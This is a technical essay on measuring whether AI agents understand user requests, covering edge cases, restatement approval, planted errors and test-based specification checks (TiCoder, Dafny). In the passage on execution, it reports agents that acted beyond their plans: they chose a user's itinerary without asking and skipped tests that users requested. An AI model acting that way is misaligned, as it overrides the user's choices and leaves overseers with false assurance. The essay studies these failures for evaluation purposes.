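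| Invoice | Readings that archive it | Readings that leave it | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid, three years old, no dispute | 8 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Paid, 120 days old but from this tax year, no dispute | 4 | 4 | 1 bit |
| Unpaid, three years old, no dispute | 4 | 4 | 1 bit |
| Unpaid, three years old, client in dispute | 2 | 6 | 0.81 bits |
| Unpaid, 120 days old but from this tax year, client in dispute | 1 | 7 | 0.54 bits |

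The last invoice is the weakest test of the four edge cases, though it looks like the hardest. Under seven of the eight readings, it should be left alone for one reason or another, so an agent can easily be right about it by accident. Invoices that test one gap at a time are more useful.

Kobalczyk and colleagues designed this ranking to help an agent choose its questions. In an animal-guessing game, the model lists 20 animals that fit the answers so far, drafts five questions and asks the one that splits the list most evenly. In a programming version, each question is a test case, like the tests that users of the coding tool TiCoder approve. The method worked better than simply asking the model for a good question. But the advantage was smaller for the more capable of the models tested (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3), so it may be slight with today's models.

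In the animal game, treating the candidates as equally likely also worked much better than weighting them by the model's own probabilities. An evaluator should be similarly wary of the agent's view, because an agent that has never thought about disputes won't propose a reading in which they matter. If the agent supplies the readings, no case will test that gap. Colleagues and other models can supply readings the agent would miss, and a few invoices drawn at random from the real folder may turn up something nobody thought of.

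*Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (2025) and *VISTA* (2026) refine the learning stage by choosing questions according to how much the answers should reveal about the later answers the model has to predict. By that standard, a question about the office worker's general attitude to tidiness is a poor one, even if the answer reveals a lot about the worker.

### Typical cases and costly ones

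A score on edge cases is low by design, so it underestimates the share of invoices the agent will handle correctly. Suppose edge cases make up a tenth of the folder, and the agent gets 80% of them and all of the easy ones right. It will handle 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 80% = 98% of the invoices as the user wants. The 98% is useful for estimating how much tidying up the user will have to do, and the 80% for judging how much the agent still has to learn.

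Neither average is much help with rare but serious mistakes. If a single invoice in a folder of 200 belongs to the client in dispute, a random sample of 20 has only a one-in-ten chance of including it. The evaluator has to add such cases deliberately and report them separately.

An agent that gets 60 randomly chosen cases right may still have an error rate near 5%, because an agent with that error rate would get through 60 cases without a mistake about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰ = 0.046). The upper limit on the error rate after n cases without an error is roughly 3 ÷ n, so getting it down to 1% takes about 300 cases, which is more than most office workers would agree to judge. When a mistake can't be undone, held-out cases are useful for finding misunderstandings but provide weak evidence that there are none.

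### What 16 out of 20 means

Suppose the office worker judges 20 held-out invoices and the agent correctly predicts 16 of the verdicts. To interpret this score, the evaluator needs a baseline and a retest. For the baseline, a fresh copy of the agent gets the request but no conversation, and it correctly predicts 12. For the retest, the worker judges the same invoices a week later without looking at the earlier answers, and 18 of the 20 verdicts match.

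Rescaled score = (agent − baseline) ÷ (retest − baseline) = (16 − 12) ÷ (18 − 12) = 0.67

The conversation produced about two thirds of the possible improvement. The baseline is needed so that the agent doesn't get credit for what anyone could guess from the request, and the retest so that it isn't penalized for failing to predict the worker's own slips.

The retest is a benchmark, but an agent can score above it. If the worker gives their usual verdict on each invoice 95% of the time, the two rounds agree only about 90% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²), because a slip in just one round breaks the match. An agent that always predicted the usual verdict would get about 19 out of 20 right, for a rescaled score of 1.17.

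With 20 cases, all of these numbers are rough. The 95% interval for 16 out of 20 runs from about 58% to 92%, and one more or one fewer correct prediction moves the rescaled score by 0.17. The improvement over the baseline could also be due to chance. Even if the conversation corrected four predictions and spoiled none, that would happen one time in sixteen if each change were equally likely to help or hurt.

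That comparison depends only on the invoices where the two runs differ. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) likewise compares two automated judges with people only on tasks where the judges disagree.

Published comparisons can rest on just as little evidence. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) learned people's priorities for heart transplants from a series of choices, then asked each person ten more random questions. Among the 13 people who had also explained their choices in words, a simple linear model correctly predicted 82.3% of the answers and the best language model 79.2%, a difference of about four answers out of 130.

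The interval also assumes that the cases are independent, which they often aren't. If all four of the agent's errors involve the client in dispute, it has misunderstood one thing, and one sentence from the worker would probably correct all four. If the errors have nothing in common, it has probably misunderstood several parts of the request. The score is 16 out of 20 either way, so the evaluator should look at the errors before reporting it.

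### Baselines and retests with real people

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 US adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, using a retest as a benchmark. Each person spoke to an AI interviewer for about two hours, answered surveys, and answered them again two weeks later. In the revised version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted each person's held-out answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the accuracies.

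| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy | As a share of the retest | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commonest answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0 |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 0.05 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 0.50 |
| Interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% | 0.67 |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% | 100% | 1 |

Dividing a prediction score by the retest score without first subtracting a baseline greatly inflates the result. Predicting the same answer for everyone reaches 75% of the retest score, and knowing a person's demographics adds almost nothing. An earlier version of the study reported 85%, with no baseline subtracted.

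*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) shows that accuracy reported as a share of people's own consistency can be misleading. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of more than 2,000 people who each answered over 500 questions, people matched their own earlier answers with 81.72% accuracy. Language models simulating them reached 71.7%, or about 88% of the retest accuracy, according to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026). But Ahn and colleagues found that predicting each question's average answer for everyone was more accurate than the language model, by 1.1 to 2.9 points, in this dataset and three others. If the score were rescaled so that this simple prediction counted as zero, the language model's score would be negative.

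In the same dataset, 61% of the variation in how people differed from the average persisted when they answered again about four weeks later, but the model's predictions accounted for only 5% of the variation, so noise alone doesn't explain the models' errors. Ahn and colleagues also suggest scoring the predictions for one person against another person's answers. If the score hardly drops, the model has learned what people in general would say.

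Knowing more about a person seems to help mainly when the information bears on the question. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) found that a model given transcripts of hour-long interviews with 46 people predicted their value-laden decisions no better than the majority answer did. For most of the model's errors, an audit by language models found nothing in the transcript that favored one option over another.

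By contrast, Park and colleagues found that their interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. In economic games with real money, where a life story is probably a poor guide, none of their prompted simulations were more accurate than simply predicting the average choice. An agent with five minutes of the office worker's time should therefore ask about invoices rather than the worker's life.

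### Many rules fit the same verdicts

A sceptic may object that correct predictions can never show that the agent has understood the user's rule, because any finite set of verdicts fits endlessly many rules. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point in 1955 with an invented word, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, but the rest would be green under one description and blue under the other.

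The same problem arises with the invoice folder. Suppose the tax year starts on 6 April. The user takes "old" to mean "from before the current tax year", while the agent has concluded that it means "from before 6 April 2026". The two rules agree on every invoice until next April, so nothing in the folder today can distinguish them. The evaluator could distinguish them with a hypothetical case, by asking what should happen to an invoice from June 2026 if the request were made in May 2027. That invoice would be old only under the user's rule.

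A rival rule matters only if it gives a different verdict from the user's on some case, so a well-chosen sample can rule out any rival that somebody has thought of by including that case. It can't rule out rivals that nobody has listed. With a random sample, the evaluator doesn't need to identify the agent's rule. If the agent matches the user on all 60 invoices drawn at random from a folder, it probably disagrees with the user on no more than about 5% of that folder, whatever rule it is following. This limit applies only to the folder sampled, and not to next year's invoices or a new kind of document, such as a credit note.

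Saul Kripke took the problem further in his 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. He imagines a person who has only ever added numbers below 57, and asks what makes it true that by "plus" they meant addition rather than "quus", which gives the same results as addition for numbers below 57 and 5 otherwise. Their past sums fit both, and Kripke's sceptic argues that nothing in the person's mind determines which one they meant.

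A user's verdict is a problematic reference for measurement if the user formed it only when asked. Until somebody asked, the office worker had no verdict on the invoice that was dated before the tax year but paid after it began. An agent that predicts that verdict wrongly has failed to guess how the worker would extend their own rule, but it hasn't misunderstood anything the worker had in mind. Verdicts that change between the test and the retest may have been formed this way, and an agent does better to ask about such cases than to predict the verdict.

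In practice people rarely confuse "plus" with "quus", because they find the same rules natural. Wojtowicz and colleagues measured how much this helps in predicting choices. Two films can differ in thousands of ways, any of which might explain why someone chose one over the other. A model restricted to ten differences that a language model had described in words, such as humor or suspense, predicted held-out choices 6.8 points better than a model restricted to ten arbitrary differences. For moral dilemmas the advantage was 8.1 points. An agent that shares people's sense of which rules are natural will usually extend the user's rule as the user would. It is most likely to go wrong where the office has an odd rule of its own, such as never touching one client's folder.

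### When the questions change the verdicts

An agent's questions can also change what the user wants, as happened when a question reminded the office worker of the audit. The agent may then predict the user's new verdicts well partly because its questions influenced them.

Li and colleagues checked whether answering GPT-4's questions had shifted people's preferences. For each test case, they compared the share of people who said yes in two groups, those who had answered the questions and those who had written a paragraph on their own, and found no sign of a shift.

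This is reassuring, but the check is coarse. If the questions made some people stricter and others more lenient, the changes would cancel out in the group averages. The comparison group had also just spent up to five minutes thinking about the same topic. Participants could look back at their conversation while judging the test cases, which may have encouraged them to stay consistent with it, although they were told to follow their intuition if the two conflicted.

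Judging cases can have a similar effect without any questions. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), developers who graded a language model's outputs refined their criteria as they went, and their grades were inconsistent.

When the evaluator compares a single user's verdicts from before and after the conversation, the retest shows how many changes to expect from ordinary inconsistency. A worker who normally repeats 18 of 20 verdicts should change about one in ten, and would change four or more out of ten only about 1% of the time, so four changes would suggest a real change of mind.

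## Asking the user to confirm a restatement

The agent restates the task in its own words, the user approves or corrects the restatement, and the agent revises it until the user approves. Checking a restatement takes about a minute, which is much less work for an office worker than judging 20 invoices and then judging them again a week later.

The user's approval is evidence that the agent has understood the request. The strength of that evidence depends mostly on how often the same user would have approved a wrong restatement.

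### Grounding, read-back and teach-back

The psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan described how people check that they have been understood in "Grounding in Communication" (1991). On their account, contributing to a conversation means both saying something and reaching a shared belief that the listener has understood it well enough for the purpose at hand. A nod or a sensible next remark is usually enough, but listeners tend to repeat a telephone number back because every digit matters. By that standard, an agent that is about to delete company records needs much stronger confirmation than the "Got it" that would be enough before choosing a font.

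Pilots must read an air traffic controller's instructions back, and the controller listens for mistakes. Controllers sometimes miss a mistake, which is called a "hearback error".

Doctors and nurses use a looser version called teach-back. The 2020 systematic review *Teach-back* uses a definition in which the educator explains something, the patient explains it back or demonstrates it, and the educator clears up any misunderstanding and checks again. *Scoping Review of Adult Emergency Department Discharge Interventions* (2025) covers seven studies of teach-back with patients going home from emergency departments. Patients understood and remembered more, but they were less satisfied, and in one study they found the method "condescending". Not all of this evidence comes from randomised trials. *The impact of teach-back on patient recall and understanding of discharge information* (Mahajan, Hogewoning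 and colleagues, 2020), for instance, is a cohort study that compared a teach-back group with a standard-discharge group, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

Few doctors seem to ask patients to restate what they've been told. *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* (2022) cites a survey in which 17.0% of internal medicine residents said they routinely asked patients to explain their discharge plans back to them.

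When an AI agent restates a request, the user is in the doctor's position and the agent is in the patient's. The medical studies support restating and correcting, since patients understood more afterwards, but they don't measure how often doctors miss a patient's misunderstanding. A patient who hasn't understood the instructions will also struggle to put them into their own words, whereas a language model can fluently paraphrase a request without having worked out what it means.

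### Two restatements of the invoice request

An agent that has been asked to clear the old invoices out of the shared folder might write this:

> I'll go through the shared folder, identify the old invoices and clear them out, so that only current ones remain.

The office worker, who wants the invoices archived, would probably approve. But the sentence fits an agent that is going to archive the files just as well as one that is going to delete them, so the approval reveals nothing about the most important gap. A better restatement would be:

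> I'll move paid invoices dated before 6 April 2026 to the Archive folder. I won't delete anything, and unpaid invoices will stay where they are. You didn't say what "old" means, so I've assumed "before this tax year". This will move 140 of the 200 files, from the 23 clients listed below.

If this agent had planned to delete the files, the worker could have seen that in the first line of the restatement. The restatement also gives an assumption the worker never stated, lists things the agent will not do, and shows the consequences. Showing the consequences helps most with gaps the agent doesn't know about. The agent has never heard of the client in dispute, so it can't list "no client is in dispute" as an assumption, but the worker may spot that client's name among the 23.

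*Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) introduces a similar format for coding agents. Tools such as Claude Code and Codex have a "plan mode", in which the agent reads the project and proposes a plan before changing any code. A Waypoint plan adds a list of what is out of scope and a note of which files and systems the agent inspected or couldn't reach. If nothing in the project supports an assumption, the agent must either schedule a check or state what happens if the assumption is false. The plan also shows important decisions beside the alternatives the agent rejected. In the invoice example, "archive" would appear next to "delete".

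All this makes a restatement longer, and people may not read to the end. One of the ten software practitioners whom Felder and colleagues interviewed would read at most one page of a plan before accepting it. Waypoint therefore collapses the details that only the agent needs. In an office, it would make sense to start with whatever could do the most damage.

### How much an approval tells the evaluator

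A user's approval doesn't guarantee that a restatement is right, because users sometimes approve wrong ones. Suppose 70% of an agent's restatements are right, and the user approves 95% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 restatements, the user would approve 665 right ones and 120 wrong ones, so about 15% of the approved restatements would be wrong.

Probability that an approved restatement is right = 66.5 ÷ (66.5 + 12) = 85%

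If the user approves 80% of wrong restatements, the probability that an approved restatement is correct is 66.5 ÷ (66.5 + 24) = 73%, barely above the 70% the evaluator started with.

| Share of wrong restatements approved | Share of all restatements approved | Share of approved restatements that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 72.5% | 92% |
| 40% | 78.5% | 85% |
| 80% | 90.5% | 73% |
| 95% | 95% | 70% |

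In this example, each approval becomes weaker evidence that the agent understood the request as the user approves more restatements. A company's high approval rate therefore doesn't prove that its agent understands people, because users may be clicking "yes" without checking the restatement.

The approval rate alone doesn't show how often people approve wrong plans. Felder and colleagues cite a deployed coding tool where engineers approved 82% of the plans. If 70% of the plans were right and engineers approved 95% of those, they must have approved about 52% of the wrong ones. If 80% were right and engineers still approved 95% of those, they must have approved 30% of the wrong ones.

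An evaluator should also run the calculation separately for the worst mistake, because an overall figure of 85% wouldn't show how often users approve it. If the AI writes "delete" in one restatement in ten when the user wants "archive", and users miss 40% of these errors, then users approve an unwanted deletion in four of every hundred requests.

### Whether people notice a wrong plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports the most discouraging numbers. In the study, 248 people worked with an agent on six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking flights. Three of the agent's plans were correct and three were flawed. About half the participants saw the plans but could not edit them, and said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome.

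Depending on the task and the group, 79–97% of these participants trusted the flawed plans and 81–97% trusted the correct ones, with an average of about 87% for both. If users likewise approved right and wrong restatements at the same rate, their approval would not be evidence that a restatement was right. A restatement with a 70% chance of being right would still have a 70% chance after the user approved it.

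This probably understates how well users can spot a misread request. Some of the flaws were technical. One plan put two currency transactions into a single step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it would skip the second. A tutorial had explained the format, but spotting this error is closer to debugging than to recognising a misread request. The participants were also checking tasks that weren't their own. An office worker who cares about the invoices should find it easier to notice the word "delete".

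*Is That Clear?* is a closer match because its faulty responses broke requirements that participants had been given. Participants who had answered the assistant's questions still accepted 52% of these faulty responses. They were judging finished responses rather than restatements, but an agent will often ask its questions before restating the task, so 52% may be a better guess than 40%. Using 52% would lower the 85% in the example to 81%.

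Letting people edit a plan doesn't necessarily help. He and colleagues found that, in the groups that could edit, one flawed plan improved slightly, from 2.0 to about 2.3 on a five-point quality scale. The three correct plans fell from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. A user who edits a correct restatement can likewise introduce a misunderstanding.

Six of the ten professional developers in the Waypoint interviews also skimmed plans, limited their time on them or approved them without scrutiny, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes", which is one reason the number of interruptions matters as well as their content. Another spent less than five minutes on a plan but then read the resulting code line by line, which wouldn't help if an agent had already deleted files.

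Felder and colleagues then had 16 people plan two features for a bookmark manager, one with Waypoint and one with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. The time from first seeing a plan to accepting one, including the agent's revisions, averaged 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 without. With Waypoint, participants made 15 corrections or additions to what the software should do, compared with 7 without it, and asked for tests or evidence 20 times, compared with 6.

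Participants were also more willing to let the agent go ahead, by half a point on a five-point scale, and 15 of the 16 said Waypoint gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do. Their scores on a short comprehension quiz didn't differ significantly, but the quiz had only three questions and could easily have missed a real difference. A format that makes people more willing to approve plans could also lead them to approve more wrong ones. The study can't rule this out because it included no planted errors.

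### Planting errors in restatements

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI-generated plan and a draft that followed it. The researchers planted one plausible fault in each of three plans: a wrong step, a missing step, or unnecessary steps. They then read each participant's written feedback to see whether it identified the fault.

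An evaluator can do much the same with restatements:

1. Start with restatements that match a complete specification of the user's intent.
2. Change one detail in some of them, for example "archive" to "delete", or drop the sentence about unpaid invoices.
3. Mix these with unaltered restatements and give them to the user in the normal interface.
4. Count the approvals separately for altered and unaltered restatements.

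A test that plants errors in restatements should also include unaltered restatements, because a user who rejects everything would catch every planted error. The planted errors should resemble the agent's real errors, since people may notice a false statement much more easily than a missing one.

Estimating precisely how often a user approves wrong restatements takes more restatements than one person will tolerate. If users approve 8 out of 20 planted errors, the estimate is 40%, but the 95% interval runs from about 19% to 64%. In the example above, the probability that an approved restatement is right could therefore be anywhere from 78% to 92%. Pooling results from many users narrows the range but averages careful readers with careless ones.

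Planted errors create risks for users as well as taking their time. The software must never carry out a planted "delete" on the real folder, so it has to stop after the user approves the restatement and immediately reveal the change. Users should agree in advance to see some altered restatements, but knowing about them will probably make users read more carefully than usual, which would make their measured error rate lower than their normal one. Some may start to distrust the agent and reject correct restatements. Ghosh and colleagues also offered a bonus for good feedback, which people don't get for checking an agent's plan at work.

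A gentler method is to hide a real restatement after the user approves it, then ask the user what the agent will do. A user who approved "delete" but answers "archive" wasn't reading closely. This method involves no deception, but it depends on the agent making enough real mistakes to count.

Ghosh and colleagues mainly tested whether an exercise could make people more critical of a plan. One group had to identify an assumption behind at least one step before giving feedback. A second, the "what if" group, had to pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third did both exercises, and a control group did neither. The group that identified assumptions accepted faulty plans least often, but the difference was statistically significant only when compared with the "what if" group, not with the control group.

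Even that result is hard to interpret, because the appendix contradicts it. In a statistical model that adjusts for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group has the lowest accuracy, 33%, against 52% for the control group. The same model gives higher accuracy on the tasks with planted errors, whereas the main results give lower accuracy on them. Both reversals would make sense if the model's figures were error rates instead of accuracy, but the paper doesn't mention this possibility. Asking users to name assumptions is a reasonable idea, but there is very little evidence for it until someone explains the discrepancy.

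### Scoring a restatement without the user

When the evaluator already has the full request, it can be compared with the AI's restatement, so nobody needs to confirm the restatement. *A Tri-Agent Framework for Evaluating and Aligning Question Clarification Capabilities* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2025) tested this with questions about supply chains. The agent receives a vague question, such as "What is the forecast?", and can't see the full version, which names a product, a warehouse and a month. It asks clarifying questions, which a simulated user answers, sometimes evasively. The agent then writes out the question as it now understands it, and a judge model compares this with the hidden version.

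The agent's final question matched the hidden one closely enough to count as a success in 87% of 200 dialogues, and scored 4.38 out of 5 for preserving the hidden question's meaning. Many failures occurred because the agent stopped too soon. For example, when the simulated user said "the upcoming summer month", the agent sometimes accepted this without finding out which month.

The same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, played the agent, the user and the judge, so the judge may have missed the same problems as the agent. For example, if the agent treated "the upcoming summer month" as clear enough, the judge could have done the same and given it a good score. Zhao and colleagues compared the judge's scores with one author's on 50 dialogues and found a correlation of 0.87, but they checked only one measure, how completely the agent had clarified the request. A high correlation also doesn't show that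 the judge's scores were right, because a judge that always scored one point too high would correlate just as well.

An older benchmark, *Tell Me More!* (Qian, He and colleagues, 2024), shows why the choice of comparison matters. The researchers annotated vague tasks with their missing details and rated each detail's importance. They then trained a small model to ask about the details and summarise what the user wanted. The model recovered over 70% of the most important missing details, and its summaries included over 96% of the user's intentions.

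The two figures are compatible because the summary was meant to collect what the user had said during the conversation, so it could be complete and still lack a detail that never came up. Similarly, an agent could summarise its conversation with the office worker perfectly and still have no information about the dispute. To measure understanding, an evaluator should therefore compare the restatement with the full specification rather than the transcript.

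### When the agent acts on something else

An agent can restate a request correctly and still do something different. In 717 cases that He and colleagues examined, the agent had a high-quality plan, but in 235 of them, about a third, the execution was wrong. In a task about a trip to Japan, the plan included asking the user to choose an itinerary. When the agent ran automatically, it picked one itself, usually one that didn't fit the request. Only about 5% of those runs came out right.

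That agent ran on GPT-3.5. Current models make far fewer mistakes of this kind, but they still make some. Felder and colleagues had agents carry out all 32 plans from their study and checked whether they followed the requests that participants had added. The agents followed 11 of 18 such requests with the ordinary plan mode and 31 of 33 with Waypoint, though the comparison is rough because the two sets of requests differed. Six of the seven failures in plan mode involved tests, final checks or working in small steps, which are easy to skip without breaking the software. All 32 results passed the researchers' tests of the required behavior, including one in which the agent had left out the planned web and mobile changes.

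An agent's action can also be right when what it says is wrong. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that talk to callers, points out that a voice agent can complete a task correctly but read the wrong confirmation code aloud. The benchmark therefore scores what the agent says separately from what it does. A caller who hears the wrong code might reject a correct action.

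The evaluator can make an approval more meaningful by tying it to the actions themselves. The office worker would approve a list of 140 files and their destinations along with the description, and the software would refuse any move that isn't on the list. The agent would have to ask again before adding a file. The list only covers the files in the folder today, but a rule that a computer can check, such as "every unpaid invoice is still in the folder", would also work next month.

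## Restating the request as tests and formal conditions

A computer can check a restatement such as "Every unpaid invoice is still in the folder." An evaluator can run the check on the real folder or a made-up one, and repeating it on the same folder gives the same result. Somebody has to read a prose restatement closely to check it, and users approve many wrong ones. A program can also compare two formal rules by looking for an invoice on which they give different results, which is hard to do reliably with two prose restatements.

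This works mainly for software and data, because the computer must be able to observe whatever the rule mentions. It can check a file's location and date. It can apply the rule about unpaid invoices only if the office records payments somewhere the computer can look them up, and no rule can determine whether a letter to the client in dispute is tactful enough.

In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) uses the title phrase to mean automatically translating what a user informally wants into specifications that a computer can check. The simplest specification is a test, which gives one input and its correct output. A condition that every output must meet covers far more cases. The most complete specifications are written in specialised languages and are complete enough for software to generate the program from them.

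His example is the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list [1,2,3,2,4], this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1,2,3,4], or deleting every number that appears more than once, which gives [1,3,4]. A language model will typically write a program that keeps one copy. If the user wanted both 2s removed, a restatement such as "I'll take the duplicates out of the list" wouldn't reveal the mistake, but a test with [1,3,4] as the expected output would.

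### Scoring a specification against known results

A specification can reject results that the user wants, or let through results that the user doesn't want. Lahiri calls a specification *sound* if it accepts correct outputs and *complete* if it rejects incorrect ones. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, measures both using only tests:

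1. Collect some inputs, together with the outputs the user considers right.
2. Check whether the specification accepts every right output. If it does, it is sound as far as these tests can show.
3. Alter each right output in up to five ways, for example by dropping a number from a list or inserting a random one.
4. Count how many of the altered outputs the specification rejects.

Completeness = altered outputs rejected ÷ all altered outputs

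The procedure doesn't need a finished program, so an evaluator can use it before the agent has done anything.

Suppose the user wants to remove every number that appears more than once, so the right output for [1,2,3,2,4] is [1,3,4]. The five altered outputs are [1,2,3,4], [1,3], [1,3,4,7], [1,1,3,4] and the empty list.

| Specification | Accepts [1,3,4]? | Altered outputs it accepts | Completeness |
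|---|---|---|---|
| The result contains each number from the input exactly once, and no others | No | [1,2,3,4] | 4/5 |
| No number appears twice in the result | Yes | [1,2,3,4], [1,3], [1,3,4,7], empty list | 1/5 |
| The result contains every number that appears once in the input, and no others | Yes | [1,1,3,4] | 4/5 |
| No number appears twice, and the result contains every number that appears once in the input, and no others | Yes | None | 5/5 |

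The specification in the top row misstates the request, yet its completeness is 4/5. A specification that rejected everything would score 5/5. Lahiri's procedure avoids this problem by measuring completeness only for specifications that pass the soundness check.

The third row uses Lahiri's own condition for this reading of "remove duplicates". It accepts [1,1,3,4] because it checks which numbers are in the result but not how often they appear. Even an expert can easily miss an omission like this.

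Completeness is a fraction because some altered outputs may still be right. If the user doesn't care about order, [4,3,1] is as good as [1,3,4], and a specification shouldn't score lower for accepting it.

### A "strong" specification that an empty list satisfies

Lahiri found a more serious hole in a published dataset. GPT-4 had written a specification for finding the elements that two lists share. It used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in checker that can prove that a program meets its specification. There were two conditions:

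- If an element is in the result, it is in both input lists.
- No element appears twice in the result.

The researchers who built the dataset had reviewed this specification and labelled it "strong", their top grade. For the inputs [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10], the specification accepts the correct output, [4,5]. But it also accepts two of the five altered outputs, [4] and [5], so its completeness is 3/5, or 0.6. It also accepts the empty list for any pair of inputs, since an empty list has no wrong or repeated elements. Changing "if" to "if and only if" in the first condition fixes the problem, because the result must then include every element the lists share.

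A program that always returned an empty list would provably meet the original specification. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) makes the general point that a specification can be good enough to verify one program and still fail to rule out wrong ones. The same problem arises in the invoice task. An agent that does nothing satisfies the condition "Every unpaid invoice is still in the folder, and no file is missing," even though that sounds like a careful summary of what the office worker wants.

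The score of 0.6 depends on which alterations the evaluator tries. Adding any number to [4,5] breaks one of the two conditions, so five additions would have given this specification a perfect score. Only dropping numbers revealed that the conditions were incomplete. The alterations should therefore resemble mistakes an agent might make, such as archiving one invoice too many or too few.

Lahiri had checked 64 of the dataset's 153 specifications at the time. With a few exceptions, those labelled strong scored above 0.66 and those labelled weak scored below it. He found two more "strong" specifications that were too weak. In three other cases, the test was wrong because someone had miscopied the expected output. One test gave the cube of 5 as 25. A failed check therefore shows only that the specification and the test disagree, and someone still has to find out which is wrong.

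### Opposite definitions of "sound" and "complete"

*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) uses these two words the other way round. It treats a specification as the set of results the specification accepts, and the intent as the set of results the user wants. It then defines each word by which set contains the other.

| | Lahiri | Dai and colleagues |
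|---|---|---|
| Sound | Accepts every result the user wants | Accepts only results the user wants (specification ⊆ intent) |
| Complete | Rejects every result the user doesn't want | Accepts every result the user wants (intent ⊆ specification) |
| GPT-4's specification for shared elements | Sound but incomplete | Complete but unsound |

Lahiri uses "soundness" for what Dai and colleagues call "completeness", and vice versa. *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark for programs that come with proofs, uses the terms as Dai and colleagues do. Anyone comparing published scores has to check which definition each one follows. In a new evaluation, it is safer to report how often the specification "accepts right results" and "rejects wrong results".

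### Asking about cases on which programs differ

The test-based scores require right outputs, and somebody has to supply them. TiCoder, a tool that Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization*, gets them from the user through very short questions:

1. The user describes a function in words.
2. A language model writes a set of candidate programs and a set of candidate tests.
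3. TiCoder runs every test on every program and picks the test that best separates the programs.
4. The user says whether the test matches what they want, by answering yes, no or undefined.
5. After a yes, TiCoder discards the programs that fail the test. After a no, it discards those that pass. After "undefined", it discards nothing.
6. TiCoder repeats steps 3 to 5 a few times, then returns the surviving programs and the tests the user approved.

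Given the request "remove duplicates", some programs would turn [1,2,3,2,4] into [1,2,3,4] and others would turn it into [1,3,4]. TiCoder could ask the user whether [1,3,4] is right, and either answer would show which result the user wants. The user doesn't have to notice the ambiguity beforehand or read any code.

The third answer is for tests that have no right answer. For example, a test might pass −4 to a square root function that only handles positive numbers, or check that today is Sunday.

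Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, choose the test with a simple ratio:

Score of a test = size of the smaller group ÷ size of the larger group

The two groups are the programs that pass the test and those that fail it. An even split scores 1, and a test that every program passes scores 0. The principle is the same as choosing the invoices on which readings of the request divide most evenly. It can also waste a question. In one example, 8 programs passed a test on an empty list, 11 failed it and 61 crashed. That test had the highest score, 8/11 or 0.73, but the function wasn't meant to handle empty lists, so the only possible answer was "undefined".

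TiCoder can only choose among the readings that the model came up with. Fakhoury and colleagues tested it with GPT-4 on 427 short Python problems, using a simulated user who always answered correctly. The top-ranked program was right for 82% of the problems after one question and 84% after five, compared with 67% for an ordinary GPT-4 suggestion. The hundred programs that the model wrote for each problem included a correct one in only 87% of cases, so further questions could have added very little. Current models would start from a much higher level, but the same limit would apply.

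### The study with 15 programmers

Fakhoury and colleagues also tested TiCoder with people. Lahiri describes the 15 participants as professional developers, but the study lists six from industry and nine from academia. Each participant did three small tasks, using a different assistant for each. Every task started with five programs, and the participant had to find the only correct one.

| Assistant | Correct evaluation of the code |
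|---|---|
| Shows all five programs | 40% |
| TiCoder, with the user judging two tests | 84% |
| TiCoder, with the user typing in the right output for two tests | 64% |

Only the rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant. Participants reported less mental effort with both versions of TiCoder, and the time they took did not differ significantly.

A small part of the improvement comes from having fewer programs to choose from. Participants who judged the tests correctly had only three or four left, which raises the success rate of guessing from 20% to between 25% and 33%. This increase is much too small to explain the whole improvement, so the tests probably also helped people understand what the programs did.

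Each percentage is based on about 15 attempts, though, and the conditions favored TiCoder. The functions were short, and the researchers had chosen tests in advance that would each catch one or two of the faulty programs. Participants also worked from a written description of somebody else's function and could ask the researchers to explain it. An office worker who hasn't fully decided what "old" means would find the questions harder.

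A wrong answer from the user can also make TiCoder discard the correct program, and no later question can recover it. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. Everyone who was shown 0 as the proposed answer for [1,2,4,6] correctly approved it, but when participants had to supply the answer themselves, half of them typed 3. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might not have caught the error if the tool had proposed 3. They recommend letting users skip a test when they aren't sure.

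### Checking one formalization against another

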